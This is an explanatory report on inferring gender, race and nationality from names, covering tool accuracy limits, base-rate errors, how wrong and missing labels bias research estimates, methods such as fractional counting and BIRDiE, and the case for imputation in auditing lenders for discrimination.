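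Sebo and colleagues then applied a 90% confidence threshold, which reduced NamSor's wrong labels from 577 to about 100, or from 4.8% to 1.1% of the labels it gave. Total error, which includes missing labels, rose from 4.8% to 21.7% because about 2,500 runners, roughly a fifth, lost their label. About 2,000 of the lost labels had been correct, more than four for every wrong one removed.

Dropping people whose names get low confidence scores may suit a company choosing between "Mr" and "Ms" on a letter, since it can leave the title out, but it doesn't suit anybody who needs every person in the data. Sebo and colleagues warn that the people dropped come disproportionately from Asian countries, where the tools' confidence scores are lower.

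A confidence threshold also helps only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong, which may not be the case for Chinese names. In *How accurate are gender detection tools in predicting the gender for Chinese names?*, Sebo (2022) submitted 20,000 given names in Pinyin, the standard system for writing Chinese in Latin letters. NamSor's average confidence was 78% for its correct labels and 76% for its wrong ones. Gender API's averages were 83% and 81%, so with either tool a user could not have found a cut-off that separated correct labels from wrong ones.

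NamSor's total error in that test was 53%, far above the 23% for Chinese runners, partly because Sebo's list counted names rather than people, so a rare name weighed as much as a common one. Names used by both sexes could also appear twice, once as female and once as male, so any label would be wrong for one of the two entries. The 53% suggests that NamSor handles Chinese names poorly, but it overstates how many Chinese people the tool would misgender.

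### Why some names say less than others

#### Romanisation

English speakers mostly learn which names belong to women and which to men, while Italian names often show gender in the last letter. In Chinese, the meaning of the written characters hints at gender, as Du and Zhang (2024) explain in *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research*. But 妍 ("beautiful"), which is common in women's names, and 炎 ("flame"), which is common in men's, are both written "yan" in Latin letters.

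Romanisation, the conversion of a name into Latin letters, can erase gender before any tool processes the name. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of 张伟, a man's name, and 张薇, a woman's name, which English-language journals both print as "Zhang Wei". Accents could show their different tones (Wěi and Wēi), but publication databases usually remove accents. Keeping them would still not distinguish every pair of names, since 妍 and 炎 share a tone as well as a romanised spelling.

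Some of this loss is avoidable, because a tool that reads Chinese can use the original characters where they survive. The Shanghai marathon, for example, published its Chinese runners' names in characters, but one of the researchers converted them to Pinyin so that all the names would be in the same form. Most scientific databases hold only the Latin version, and the problem is growing. Du and Zhang report that Chinese authors' share of international papers rose from 4.7% in 2002 to 19.7% in 2022.

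#### Shared surnames

For Black Americans, the information is missing for a different reason. They share surnames with White Americans as a legacy of slavery. A tool that assigns the hard label "White" to every Smith makes the best possible guess from the surname, but it is wrong about every Black Smith.

The same thing happens with any name that two groups share. A hard label assigns everyone with the name to the larger group, so all the errors fall on the smaller one. For most surnames that Black Americans have, White bearers outnumber Black bearers, so the errors fall mainly on Black Americans. In a sample of North Carolina voters, Pipal and colleagues found that a tool using only surnames labelled 82% of Black voters as White.

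A similar overlap probably affected Filipino scholars, since many Filipino families have surnames that date from Spanish rule. The race tools could not classify scholars as Middle Eastern because they took their categories from American census and voter records, which had no such category.

#### Rare names

A tool has little data on rare names. If the only three people with a name in its reference data are women, it may be a woman's name, or it may be used by both men and women and the three are women by chance. If nobody in the data has the name, a lookup table provides no basis for a guess.

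Lockhart and colleagues suggest that tools should report unfamiliar names separately from names like Leslie, for which the data are plentiful but mixed. The distinction is useful because more records would settle what an unfamiliar name usually indicates, but would only confirm that both men and women are called Leslie.

### The limit on accuracy

Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, tried to measure how much such classification could still improve. They built a free classifier from 36 public sources covering more than 500,000 names from over 150 countries. They then sorted names by how common they were and how strongly they indicated gender, and tested the classifier on three datasets of academics.

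Between 76% and 88% of the academics had common names that nearly always belong to one sex, such as Anita or Jose. The classifier matched the recorded gender of about 99% of them. Another 4 to 8% had names used by both sexes everywhere, such as Kim, and the classifier matched only about 70% of them. The remaining people had names that were rare, absent from the sources, or linked to different genders in different countries or decades.

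For a mixed name, the Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate any program can achieve in a given population from the name alone. In the earlier example, the rate for Leslie was 23%, the share of Leslies who were not women. Leslie is split more evenly in Van Buskirk and colleagues' worldwide data, so the rate there is 42%. For Kim, it is 33%.

The tested tools were already close to the limit. In one dataset, four paid services and the free classifier each matched between 93.8% and 95.4% of the recorded labels, and a simple average of the 36 sources did about as well as a more elaborate statistical model. Across datasets, the proportion of mixed and unknown names explained 80% of the variation in the classifier's performance. For a user choosing a tool, small differences between products therefore matter less than whose names are on the list.

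Telling a tool where a person comes from has brought little or no consistent improvement, though it seems an obvious way to resolve names such as Andrea. Van Buskirk and colleagues guessed each person's country from the full name and then used that country's records, which changed few labels and brought no consistent gain. A guessed country may be wrong, but recorded nationality did not help much either in the marathon data. It reduced Gender API's total error from 8.7% to 7.5% and left NamSor's almost unchanged.

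#### Labelling unknown names male

When a name is missing from the reference data, a developer can either give no answer or guess. NamSor returns a guess, and for names that appeared in none of the 36 sources, its labels matched the recorded gender 72 to 77% of the time. Van Buskirk and colleagues found that labelling every unknown name male did about as well, with up to 77.5% correct, because most of the academics with unknown names were men.

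A rule that labels everyone a man gets every man right and every woman wrong. Its accuracy depends entirely on the share of men in the sample and would fall sharply in a profession made up mostly of women. A single accuracy figure can therefore reward bad practice, because a company that competes on overall accuracy has a reason to guess the majority group whenever it lacks data on a name. Customers cannot easily notice this if the company keeps its method secret.

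### Whether newer models can do better

Du and Zhang object that Van Buskirk and colleagues drew their conclusion mainly from English and other languages written in Latin letters. They built a model for Pinyin names. During training, one part of the model learns to predict which characters each syllable could represent, and another learns to imitate a second model that predicts gender from the actual characters. Once trained, the model needs only the Pinyin, and it was 10 to 20% more accurate, in relative terms, than commercial services.

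The commercial services did not use all the information in a Pinyin name, so a better model could improve on them. But no model can learn to work out from the Pinyin alone which of two characters a particular "Yan" stands for. On the most ambiguous Chinese names that Pipal and colleagues tested, every tool, including the language models, was right for 51 to 52% of people, and the best possible accuracy was only about 55%.

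The limit depends on what a tool receives, so extra information about a person can raise it. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that adding details such as party registration made language models more accurate at inferring ethnicity. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave GPT-5 the user names and display names from 263 American profiles on X. It got gender right for 94% of them, race for 69% and age group for 35%. When the researchers added each user's self-description, three posts and a photograph, accuracy rose to 85% for race and 58% for age group. (They used an older model, GPT-4o, for the step with photographs.)

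These figures are probably too high. Annotators assigned users' "true" race mainly from their selfies, so the model was partly tested on the same evidence that annotators had used to label them. Annotators also used first names as a clue to gender and excluded anyone whose profile was ambiguous. The study still shows a drawback of using more than names, since somebody must collect people's photographs and posts to guess what they have not been asked.

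### Nationality

Newer models have made a larger difference to guesses about nationality. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) compared twelve methods on romanised names from 99 nationalities. The best conventional program, which learned the letter combinations typical of each nationality, was right 48.1% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, scored 75.9% when simply asked and 77.6% when told to check its first answer.

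The conventional programs were trained on only about 600 names from each country, so they were probably far below the limit. The language model could draw on the text about people and places in its training data. Inoshita's second study, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), used this knowledge more directly. It prompted a model to recall real, famous people with the same or a similar name, then took a vote among their nationalities. Accuracy rose to 81.7%. However, if some people in the test set are famous, the model may have recognised them, and it would do worse on people nobody has written about.

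The remaining errors in the first study have several causes. In almost a tenth of its wrong answers, the language model labelled an English or Welsh person British, or a Tamil person Indian, which are hardly errors. Other errors reflect the limits of what can be inferred from a name. The model took Uruguayans for Argentines, and it labelled a Guatemalan named José Manuel Hernández Mexican. It also labelled a Kenyan named Santokh Singh Matharu Indian, because the name suggests Indian ancestry but doesn't show that the family has become Kenyan.

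When the language model in Inoshita's study got a nationality wrong, it named a country in the right region 43% of the time, compared with 41% for the conventional program. This small difference gives little support to Inoshita's argument that language models, unlike conventional programs, tend to make "near-miss" errors within the right region. The language model placed more people in the right region overall mainly because it got more nationalities right. It was less accurate for the nationalities with the fewest names in the dataset (73%) than for those with the most (81%).

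Every nationality in this test had between 500 and 800 names, so Uruguayans were almost as numerous as Argentines. In an ordinary list of customers or voters, one group is often many times larger than another, which changes how reliable a label is.

### Why most labels can be wrong when a group is small

Suppose a tool is 95% accurate for everyone, and a company uses it to find the 200 members of a minority in a list of 10,000 people.

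| | Flagged as minority | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority members | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 190 of the 200 members of the minority. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 people, which is 490. Of the 680 people flagged, only 190, or 28%, belong to the minority. The tool's 95% accuracy is the chance that it labels a given person correctly. A customer might mistake it for the chance that a flagged person is a member, and so expect 95% of the flagged people to be members.

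The result depends heavily on the group's share of the list, which statisticians call its base rate. If the minority had 2,000 members instead of 200, the same tool would flag 2,300 people and be right about 83% of them. With only 200 members, the tool would have to be right about 99.8% of everyone else for 90% of the people it flagged to belong to the minority. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a useless program that flagged nobody would still be 98% accurate on this list.

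A frequency table usually avoids this failure in the population it came from, because it flags a name only if most people with that name belong to the group. The failure returns when the group is rarer in the target population than in the original one. The same mismatch overstated the number of women among the Leslies in mathematical sociology. Suppose that 60% of the people with a certain surname belong to a minority that makes up 20% of the country. In a town where the minority makes up only 2% of residents, and the surname is as common within each group as it is nationally, Bayes' rule implies that about 11% of people with the surname belong to the minority. The table would still flag all of them, and would be wrong about nearly nine in ten.

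Equal error rates do not guarantee a correct headcount either. The tool in the example is equally accurate for both groups, but it flags 680 people, or 6.8% of the list, when the minority is really 2%. The count would be right only if the tool wrongly flagged as many people as it missed. Van Buskirk and colleagues point out that a tool which makes any mistakes cannot, in general, have both equal error rates and equal numbers of errors unless the groups are the same size. The tool in the example misses 10 members of the minority, so for a correct count it could wrongly flag only 10 of the other 9,800 people, an error rate of 0.1% compared with 5% for the minority.

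## How missing and wrong labels distort research findings

Researchers who infer gender or race from names usually want a total or a comparison, such as the number of Black authors in a field or the gap between two groups' loan approval rates. Wrong labels distort these results because each measured group then includes people who belong to another. Missing labels also distort them, since people without a label drop out of the data and the study describes only those whose names the tool could classify.

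### Wrong labels mix the groups

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and that 20% of A and 70% of B belong to a certain political party. The true gap is 50 percentage points. A tool that guesses each member's group from their name mislabels 10% of A and 30% of B, at random within each group.

| | True members of A | True members of B | Party members | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
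| Labelled A | 900 | 300 | 390 of 1,200 | 32.5% |
| Labelled B | 100 | 700 | 510 of 800 | 63.75% |

The measured gap is 31 points. The 300 members of B mislabeled as A raise the rate for A, and the 100 members of A mislabeled as B lower the rate for B. Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". Even with a million people in each group, the measured gap would still be 31 points, and the researcher would be more confident in that inaccurate figure.

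When the errors are random within each group, the shrinkage depends on how often each label is right:

measured gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are correct + share of B labels that are correct − 1)

In the example, 75% of the A labels and 87.5% of the B labels are correct, so the measured gap is 62.5% of the true one. These percentages depend on group sizes as well as on the tool. If the same tool labelled 1,900 members of A and 100 of B, only 70 of its 260 B labels would be correct, and the measured gap would fall to about 13 points. The same error rates therefore shrink the measured gap more when the minority is small.

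A measured gap between groups is a safe minimum only if labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. Otherwise, the errors can widen the gap. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) give the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. An advantaged group has 70 members in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one, and a disadvantaged group has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. Suppose a tool guesses group from address, labelling everyone in the rich neighbourhood "advantaged" and everyone in the poor one "disadvantaged". The disadvantaged members it mislabels are exactly those who got loans, and the measured approval rates are 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

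The measured gap can be larger than the true gap even when the lender favours the disadvantaged group. In a second example, that group's approval rate is ten points higher than its neighbours' in both places, but most of its members still live where few people get loans. The true overall gap is 10 points, and the measured gap is 46.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicant's race. The public files leave out surnames, so they guessed race from the neighbourhood alone. Hard labels made Black and Hispanic approval rates look lower than they were, which overstated both groups' disadvantage. Researchers checking earlier lending audits had noticed such exaggeration but had not explained it. A tool that also used surnames would rely less on the neighbourhood and might exaggerate the disadvantage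 less.

### Missing labels change who is studied

In the earlier example of 1,000 members per group, suppose that the tool gives no label to 500 members of B but labels everyone else correctly. It skips 400 of the 700 who belong to the party and 100 of the 300 who do not. Of the 500 who remain, 300 belong to the party, so the measured rate for B is 60% instead of 70%, and the gap between the groups is 40 points instead of 50. This selection bias arises because the people left in the data differ from those left out.

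If the tool had skipped half of the party members in B and half of everyone else in B, the rate for B would have stayed at 70%. Missing labels therefore distort a comparison of rates only when they are related to the outcome within a group. A headcount, by contrast, is distorted whenever the tool skips a larger share of one group than of another. In both versions of the example, B makes up half of the population but only a third of the people with labels.

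#### Thresholds

Confidence thresholds distort headcounts because some groups have more distinctive names than others. Sebo and colleagues found that a threshold for inferring gender removed mostly people from Asian countries. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues had earlier shown a similar problem for race in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2022). They inferred the race of 1.6 million scientists at American institutions who were first authors of papers published between 2008 and 2019.

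A 90% threshold assigns an author to a racial or ethnic group only if at least 90% of people with that name belong to it. An author named Rodriguez counts as Hispanic, because 94% of people with that surname are, and one named Washington counts as Black, because 92% are. An author named Lee is dropped, because Lees are 44% Asian, 37% White and 17% Black. Few surnames are as distinctively Black as Washington. Kozlowski and colleagues tested surnames, first names and several combinations of the two. At the 90% threshold, every version severely undercounted Black authors, and most overcounted White authors.

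Their remedy is fractional counting, the method that counts 100 people named Leslie as 77 women. One person named Lee adds 0.44 to the Asian total, 0.37 to the White total and 0.17 to the Black total. This keeps everyone in the count without assigning anyone a single racial label.

Kozlowski and colleagues also used fractional counting as the benchmark for the thresholds, so their comparison cannot show that fractional counting gives the right totals. The method assumes that scientists named Lee have the same racial mix as all Americans named Lee. By their estimate, Asian authors make up about 24% of the scientists with listed surnames but 5% of the population. Fractional counting with Census shares would therefore undercount Asian authors, for the same reason that the table for Leslie undercounted women in the sociology of gender.

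In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, errors varied within racial groups as well as between them. If a tool's accuracy in identifying Black scholars varies with their parents' education, fractional counting could get the number of Black authors right and still misstate how many of them come from highly educated families. A researcher studying race and class together would need to know how errors vary with both.

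#### Hard labels without a threshold

The undercount can persist even when everyone is labelled. Suppose ten voters each have a 40% probability of being Black and a 60% probability of being White. The probabilities add up to four Black voters, but assigning each voter the more likely label gives none. Even if the probabilities are perfectly accurate, converting them into labels produces this undercount.

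In *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in a widely used commercial voter file from TargetSmart. Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, the file labeled 28.2% fewer people as Black than had reported being Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000. Probabilities that were too low for Black voters accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and converting the probabilities to labels accounted for the other 11.9. An 80% threshold made the undercount worse and left about a third of the voters without a label.

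A campaign that sends one of two leaflets to each voter has to give each voter a single label, so it cannot use probabilities directly. For such cases, Dong and colleagues propose choosing all the labels together, so that the number of people labelled Black equals the sum of everyone's probabilities of being Black. Some voters then receive a label other than their most probable one, which lowered accuracy slightly, from 84.4% to 84.1%. The method removes the error that comes from converting probabilities to labels, but the totals are still wrong if the probabilities are wrong.

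### What language models leave out

Pipal and colleagues tested whether the high accuracy of language models leads to accurate research findings. They compared seven traditional tools with three small language models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B). The three datasets covered 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, 19,998 North Carolina voters with self-reported race, and 300 authors cited in political science journals, whom a research assistant had classified from public profiles. Larger and newer models may refuse or err at different rates.

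Among the voters, Haiku appeared more accurate than pyethnicity, the best traditional tool, because it skipped difficult names. Haiku labelled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct, the highest conditional accuracy of any tool. Pyethnicity labelled everyone, with 78.5% accuracy. On the voters whom Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time. When the researchers excluded the half of voters for whom pyethnicity was least confident, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

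Haiku also skipped some groups more often than others. It gave no label to 75% of Black voters and 68% of White voters, but to 29% of Asian and 18% of Hispanic voters. It correctly labelled only 17% of all Black voters in the sample, about the same share as a plain surname table did.

Easy names explain less of the models' performance on the other datasets. Haiku labelled 8% of the Chinese names, and on those that Genderize.io also labelled, the two were equally accurate. Gemini labelled 28% and was still more accurate than Genderize.io on the names both labelled, matching the more common gender for 88% of them, compared with 81% for Genderize.io. Among the political scientists, Haiku did better than a surname table on a sample chosen to contain many hard cases. After the researchers weighted the sample to represent all the cited authors, the two were about equally accurate, and each labelled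 about two-thirds of the authors.

Missing labels can be filled in by keeping Haiku's labels and using pyethnicity to classify everyone else. In a population with the country's racial mix, this combination classified 83.5% of people correctly, compared with 83.4% for pyethnicity alone. It would have classified 86.8% correctly if Haiku had skipped names at random. But the names Haiku skipped were mostly also hard for pyethnicity to classify, so combining the two barely improved accuracy.

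Small changes in the request can also change whose labels are missing. In a trial on 2,000 voters, telling Haiku a voter's county reduced the share it labelled from 54% to 31%, although the county makes race easier to guess. With one rewording, it left 99% of names unlabelled. Pipal and colleagues suggest that a request draws more refusals when it looks like a question about an identifiable individual. If a study doesn't report the exact wording, readers can't judge whom it excluded.

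### Separating the two kinds of bias

Pipal and colleagues also matched the voters to their party registration and year of birth. Among White voters, 20.4% were registered Democrats, compared with 73.3% of Black voters, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. Hard labels from every tool understated this gap by 36% to 65%. Haiku's labels came closest, with a gap of 33.8 points.

Age gave a different result. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Every traditional tool's hard labels understated this gap, but Haiku's put it at 10.3 years. Gemini's and Qwen's also overstated it, though by much less. Researchers therefore cannot assume that labelling errors always shrink a gap.

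Because the voters had reported their race, the researchers could divide each tool's total bias into two parts:

total bias = misclassification + selection

misclassification = gap using the tool's labels − gap using true race among the people the tool labelled

selection = gap using true race among the people the tool labelled − true gap for everyone

The two parts always add up to the total because the gap using true race among the labelled people is added in one and subtracted in the other. Splitting the total this way requires no assumption about why labels are wrong or missing, but it does require knowing people's true race. A researcher without that information could estimate both parts by surveying a sample of the people, including some the tool left unlabelled.

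The same tool, applied to the same voters, can be biased mainly by missing labels in one comparison and mainly by wrong labels in another. Among the voters Haiku labelled, the true age gap was 8.7 years, compared with 4.3 among all voters. Leaving out the unlabelled voters therefore added 4.4 years to the gap, and wrong labels added the remaining 1.6 years of bias. For party registration, wrong labels produced about 15 of the 19 points of bias and missing labels about 4.

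Almost all of the age gap due to selection came from voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown". Black voters in this group averaged 55 years old, compared with 50 for all Black voters. A plausible reason is that older Black Americans less often have distinctive first names. Kozlowski and colleagues note that such names became more popular after the 1960s, and Pipal and colleagues say that their results fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. Black voters whom Haiku explicitly refused to classify averaged 47.5, which offset part of the effect.

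Researchers often correct for missing people by giving more weight to the members of underrepresented groups who remain. Here, weighting would restore the number of Black voters but not their ages, because the ones Haiku labelled were younger than the ones it skipped. Filling the gaps with pyethnicity's labels cut the age bias from 6.0 years to about 0.1 years. But it raised the bias in the registration gap from 19 points to 26, because some of those labels were wrong.

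### Estimating a gap from probabilities

Hard labels discard the uncertainty in each guess, so a natural alternative is to use the probabilities directly. The two main ways to do this can give very different results from the same data.

Suppose a town has only two surnames, Hale and Moss, with 1,000 people each. The Hales are 80% group A and 20% group B, and the Mosses are 20% group A and 80% group B. As before, 20% of A and 70% of B belong to the party, whatever their surname. The researcher does not know anyone's group, but can see that 30% of the Hales and 60% of the Mosses belong to the party.

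| Method | Estimated rate for A | Estimated rate for B | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Weighting | 36% | 54% | 18 points |
| BIRDiE | 20% | 70% | 50 points |

With hard labels, researchers count everyone named Hale as a member of group A and everyone named Moss as a member of group B, so each surname's rate becomes the estimated rate for its group.

#### Weighting

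Weighting counts each person towards every group, in proportion to the probabilities. The estimated rate for A is an average over everyone in the town, in which a Hale has a weight of 0.8 and a Moss a weight of 0.2:

rate for A = (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60%) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 36%

This is the fractional counting that Kozlowski and colleagues recommend, applied to an outcome. The estimate is too high because weighting assigns every Hale in either group the same 30% chance of party membership, but the few Hales in group B account for almost half of the party members named Hale.

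Weighting gives the right gap if, among people with the same name and address, group membership tells us nothing more about the outcome. Chen and colleagues proved that otherwise the error in a group's estimated rate, in a large sample, is

−(average covariance of group membership and outcome among people with the same name and address) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

Covariance measures how much two things vary together. Among the Hales it is 0.8 × 0.2 × (20% − 70%), or −8 points, and it is the same among the Mosses. Group A is half of the town, so the error is 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 points, the difference between 36% and 20%. The formula also shows that weighting understates the gap if one group does worse than the other even among people with the same name and address. In the mortgage data, weighting understated the gap, while hard labels overstated it.

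The condition is plausible when a decision-maker knows no more about people than the researcher does. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* gives the examples of a manager who reads job applications on paper and can infer race only from the name and address, and an algorithm whose inputs are all included in the researcher's proxy. For party registration, the condition would require Black and White voters named Smith in the same area to register as Democrats at the same rate, which is hard to believe.

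A headcount needs only accurate probabilities, not this condition. Black voters made up 25% of the sample drawn by Pipal and colleagues. Adding up pyethnicity's probabilities gave 24.7%, while Haiku's hard labels gave 9.7%. The match was close partly because the sample contained equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters, much like the balanced data on which Li trained pyethnicity. When the researchers reweighted the voters to match the state's real electorate, the same probabilities overstated the Black share by 5.6 percentage points. Fractional counting is therefore reasonable for headcounts when the probabilities suit the population, but it is a poor choice for most comparisons of outcomes.

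#### BIRDiE

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* introduced Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE) to replace weighting where race itself affects the outcome. BIRDiE instead assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. For example, it assumes that White voters named Smith are as likely to register as Democrats as their White neighbours named Thomas.

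In the invented town this means that members of A have the same rate a whether their name is Hale or Moss, and members of B have the same rate b. The observed rates then give two equations:

0.8a + 0.2b = 30%

0.2a + 0.8b = 60%

The only solution is a = 20% and b = 70%, the true rates. Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a handful of racial categories, so there are far more equations than unknowns, and chance variation means they can't all hold exactly. BIRDiE estimates the rates that fit best. It starts from the BISG probabilities and a first estimate of each group's rates. It then uses each person's outcome to revise that person's probabilities, which raises the estimated probability that a registered Democrat named Smith is Black. It calculates new rates from the revised probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

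The correct answer in the town depends on the assumption about surnames. Suppose the outcome is a reply from an employer who reacts only to the surname, answering 30% of the Hales and 60% of the Mosses. Members of A would then receive replies 36% of the time and members of B 54% of the time, a true gap of 18 points. Weighting would give exactly this figure, while BIRDiE's 50 points would be nearly three times the true gap. The researcher would see the same figures in both cases, so the choice between the methods has to rest on knowledge of how the outcome comes about, not on the data.

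BIRDiE is therefore unsuitable when people react to the name itself, as in the studies of whether journalists mention authors with East Asian names. It also fails if a campaign uses surnames to decide whom to mobilise. Broad racial categories cause a less obvious problem. Among Asian Americans, for example, a surname may indicate whether a family came from India or Vietnam, and incomes differ between the two groups. Researchers can check for this by sorting surnames by likely country of origin and adding that to the analysis. If the estimate barely changes, this violation is less of a concern.

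### How well the estimators work

BIRDiE's developers tested it on a million North Carolina voters whose race they knew. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 points. Weighting estimated the gap at 24.1 points, hard labels at 32.5, and the developers' preferred version of BIRDiE at 48.5. Pipal and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own sample and added the age gap.

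| Method | Gap in Democratic registration (points) | Age gap (years) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Hard labels, BISG with census tract | 28.9 | 1.6 |
| Hard labels, pyethnicity | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Hard labels, Haiku | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Hard labels, Haiku with pyethnicity filling gaps | 26.7 | 4.2 |
| Weighting, BISG with census tract | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighting, pyethnicity | 20.6 | 3.3 |
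| BIRDiE, BISG with county | 54.1 | 4.9 |
| BIRDiE, BISG with census tract | 54.9 | 3.8 |

For party registration, the choice of estimator mattered more than the choice of tool. Switching from hard labels to BIRDiE on the same BISG probabilities reduced the error from 24 points to 2, while the best and worst tools for hard labels differed by about 15 points. The evidence is weaker for age, where BIRDiE was about as accurate as Haiku with the gaps filled in and the sample was too small to rank them.

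Both tests used party registration in one state, an outcome on which Black and White voters differ sharply, so they are weaker evidence about outcomes with small racial gaps. The result also depends on how BIRDiE treats geography. The estimates in the table assume that neither Black nor White voters' rate of Democratic registration varies by county. When Pipal and colleagues let the rates vary by county and used surnames alone to estimate race, BIRDiE understated the gap by as much as 12 points. Half of the counties had fewer than 80 voters in the sample, too few to separate the groups with such imprecise probabilities. With census-tract data, every version's estimate was within 2.3 points of the true gap.

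A researcher without true labels can run several versions of the analysis and compare the results. Widely different results are a warning, although similar results may all be wrong in the same way. For age, letting rates vary by county changed the census-tract estimate from 3.8 years to 1.8, which would have given a researcher reason to doubt that estimate.

Place also causes problems when it affects the outcome within a racial group, for example if Black applicants in poor districts receive fewer loans than Black applicants elsewhere. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes how to avoid this by estimating race from the surname alone. The estimated gap then approaches the true gap as the sample grows, but it is less precise because surnames separate Black from White Americans poorly. The method therefore suits a large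 lender's records better than a survey of a few thousand people.

More accurate guesses about individuals do not necessarily improve a study's estimates. Pipal and colleagues combined the BISG probabilities with the language models' answers, which raised the share of voters whose most probable race was correct from 74% to as much as 79%. BIRDiE's estimates did not clearly improve and, if anything, became slightly worse. The language models used the same surnames as BISG, so combining the two counted that evidence twice and made the probabilities too extreme.

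In theory, BIRDiE needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 70% of the people given a 70% probability of being Black are Black. In a second experiment, the researchers recalibrated the BISG probabilities using voters of known race. The new probabilities predicted race better, yet BIRDiE's error in the registration gap rose from 2 points to 10. BIRDiE may have done well with the original probabilities partly because errors happened to cancel.

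Pipal and colleagues know of no validated equivalent for gender, or for race outside the United States. Weighting an outcome by Genderize.io's probabilities has the same problem as weighting by race probabilities. A few researchers have begun to extend the method. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the Census table of names with lists of names typical of each group. It then tests BIRDiE with the resulting probabilities on religious sect in Lebanon and on voters in Florida and North Carolina. A researcher who wants to compare men's and women's outcomes still needs a sample of people whose gender is known, including people whose names the tool could not classify.

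## The case for inference: detecting discrimination when race or sex was not recorded

Regulators and researchers go on inferring race and sex despite these errors, because they often have no other way to learn whether a lender, an employer or a government agency treats some groups worse than others. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can show that a practice disadvantages a group without knowing, at least roughly, which of the people affected belong to it.
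2. In many important settings, the law bars organisations from collecting that information, or they lack it for other reasons.
3. Name-based inference can supply group estimates that are good enough to act on.
4. Uncovering and stopping discrimination does more good than the guessing does harm.

The argument supports imputation but not sorting individuals. Dong and Wang (2026) concede in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that the boundary between the two is fuzzy, since an advertiser can use BISG's probabilities to choose who sees an ad.

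### Whether an auditor needs to know race

One objection is that decision-makers cannot discriminate by race if they never learn it, so the best protection is not to record it. American credit law partly follows this reasoning. According to Dong and Wang, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally sought to prevent intentional discrimination by restricting what information lenders could collect.

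Leaving race off a form prevents a clerk from rejecting people for the box they ticked, but the clerk can still guess their race from their names, and a rule that never mentions race can still affect one group more than another. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects tax returns for audit without data on race, yet it audited Black taxpayers several times as often as others.

A better objection is that some discrimination can be proved without statistics on real people. An internal email may be enough, or an experimenter can send employers matched applications under different names. But neither method can show how much more a bank's Black customers paid last year, because an email contains only what somebody wrote down and an experiment measures how employers respond to invented applicants. The first premise therefore holds for measuring disparities in past decisions, but not for every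 way of proving discrimination.

Groups may differ in income, debts or other relevant respects, so a disparity between them is not necessarily discrimination. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which is applying a neutral policy that harms one group more without a good enough justification. Inference matters most for disparate impact, because a neutral policy leaves no emails showing an intent to discriminate.

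### Why the data are missing

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* describes a dilemma in credit law, which requires lenders to treat racial groups fairly but bars them from recording race. Dong and Wang add that the IRS and the US patent office are often not allowed to collect race or sex, and that France avoids racial statistics on principle.

Instead of relying on inference, a legislature that can require audits could require car lenders to ask applicants their race. American mortgage lenders already record it. Self-reports would be better evidence than guesses, but they would not cover loans made before the question was added, and people may not answer if they distrust the institution asking.

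That distrust is also a reason for caution. The case for inference is weaker when customers saw the question and left it blank, because inferring the answer overrides their choice. This problem doesn't arise when the law forbids a lender to ask, since no customer has declined to answer.

Sometimes the data exist, but the people who need them cannot use them. Researchers have linked tax records to self-reported race from the census, mainly to study subjects other than taxation. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that legal and institutional constraints prevented them from doing the same for audits. They had to infer race instead, because of rules that Congress and the agencies could change.

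### Car loans and the Ally settlement

American car dealers often arrange their customers' loans. The lender quotes the dealer an interest rate, and the dealer may charge the customer more and keep some of the difference. In March 2013 the CFPB warned lenders that they could be liable if these markups left minority borrowers paying more, even if the lender had not intended it.

That December, the CFPB and the Justice Department announced a settlement with Ally Financial, one of the country's largest car lenders. Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, so the agencies used BISG. They estimated that markups were higher than those for White borrowers by about 0.29 percentage points for Black borrowers, 0.22 points for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers, and 0.20 points for Hispanic borrowers. This cost a typical minority borrower $200 to $300 over the life of the loan. Ally agreed to pay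 an $18 million penalty and $80 million in compensation for an estimated 235,000 borrowers.

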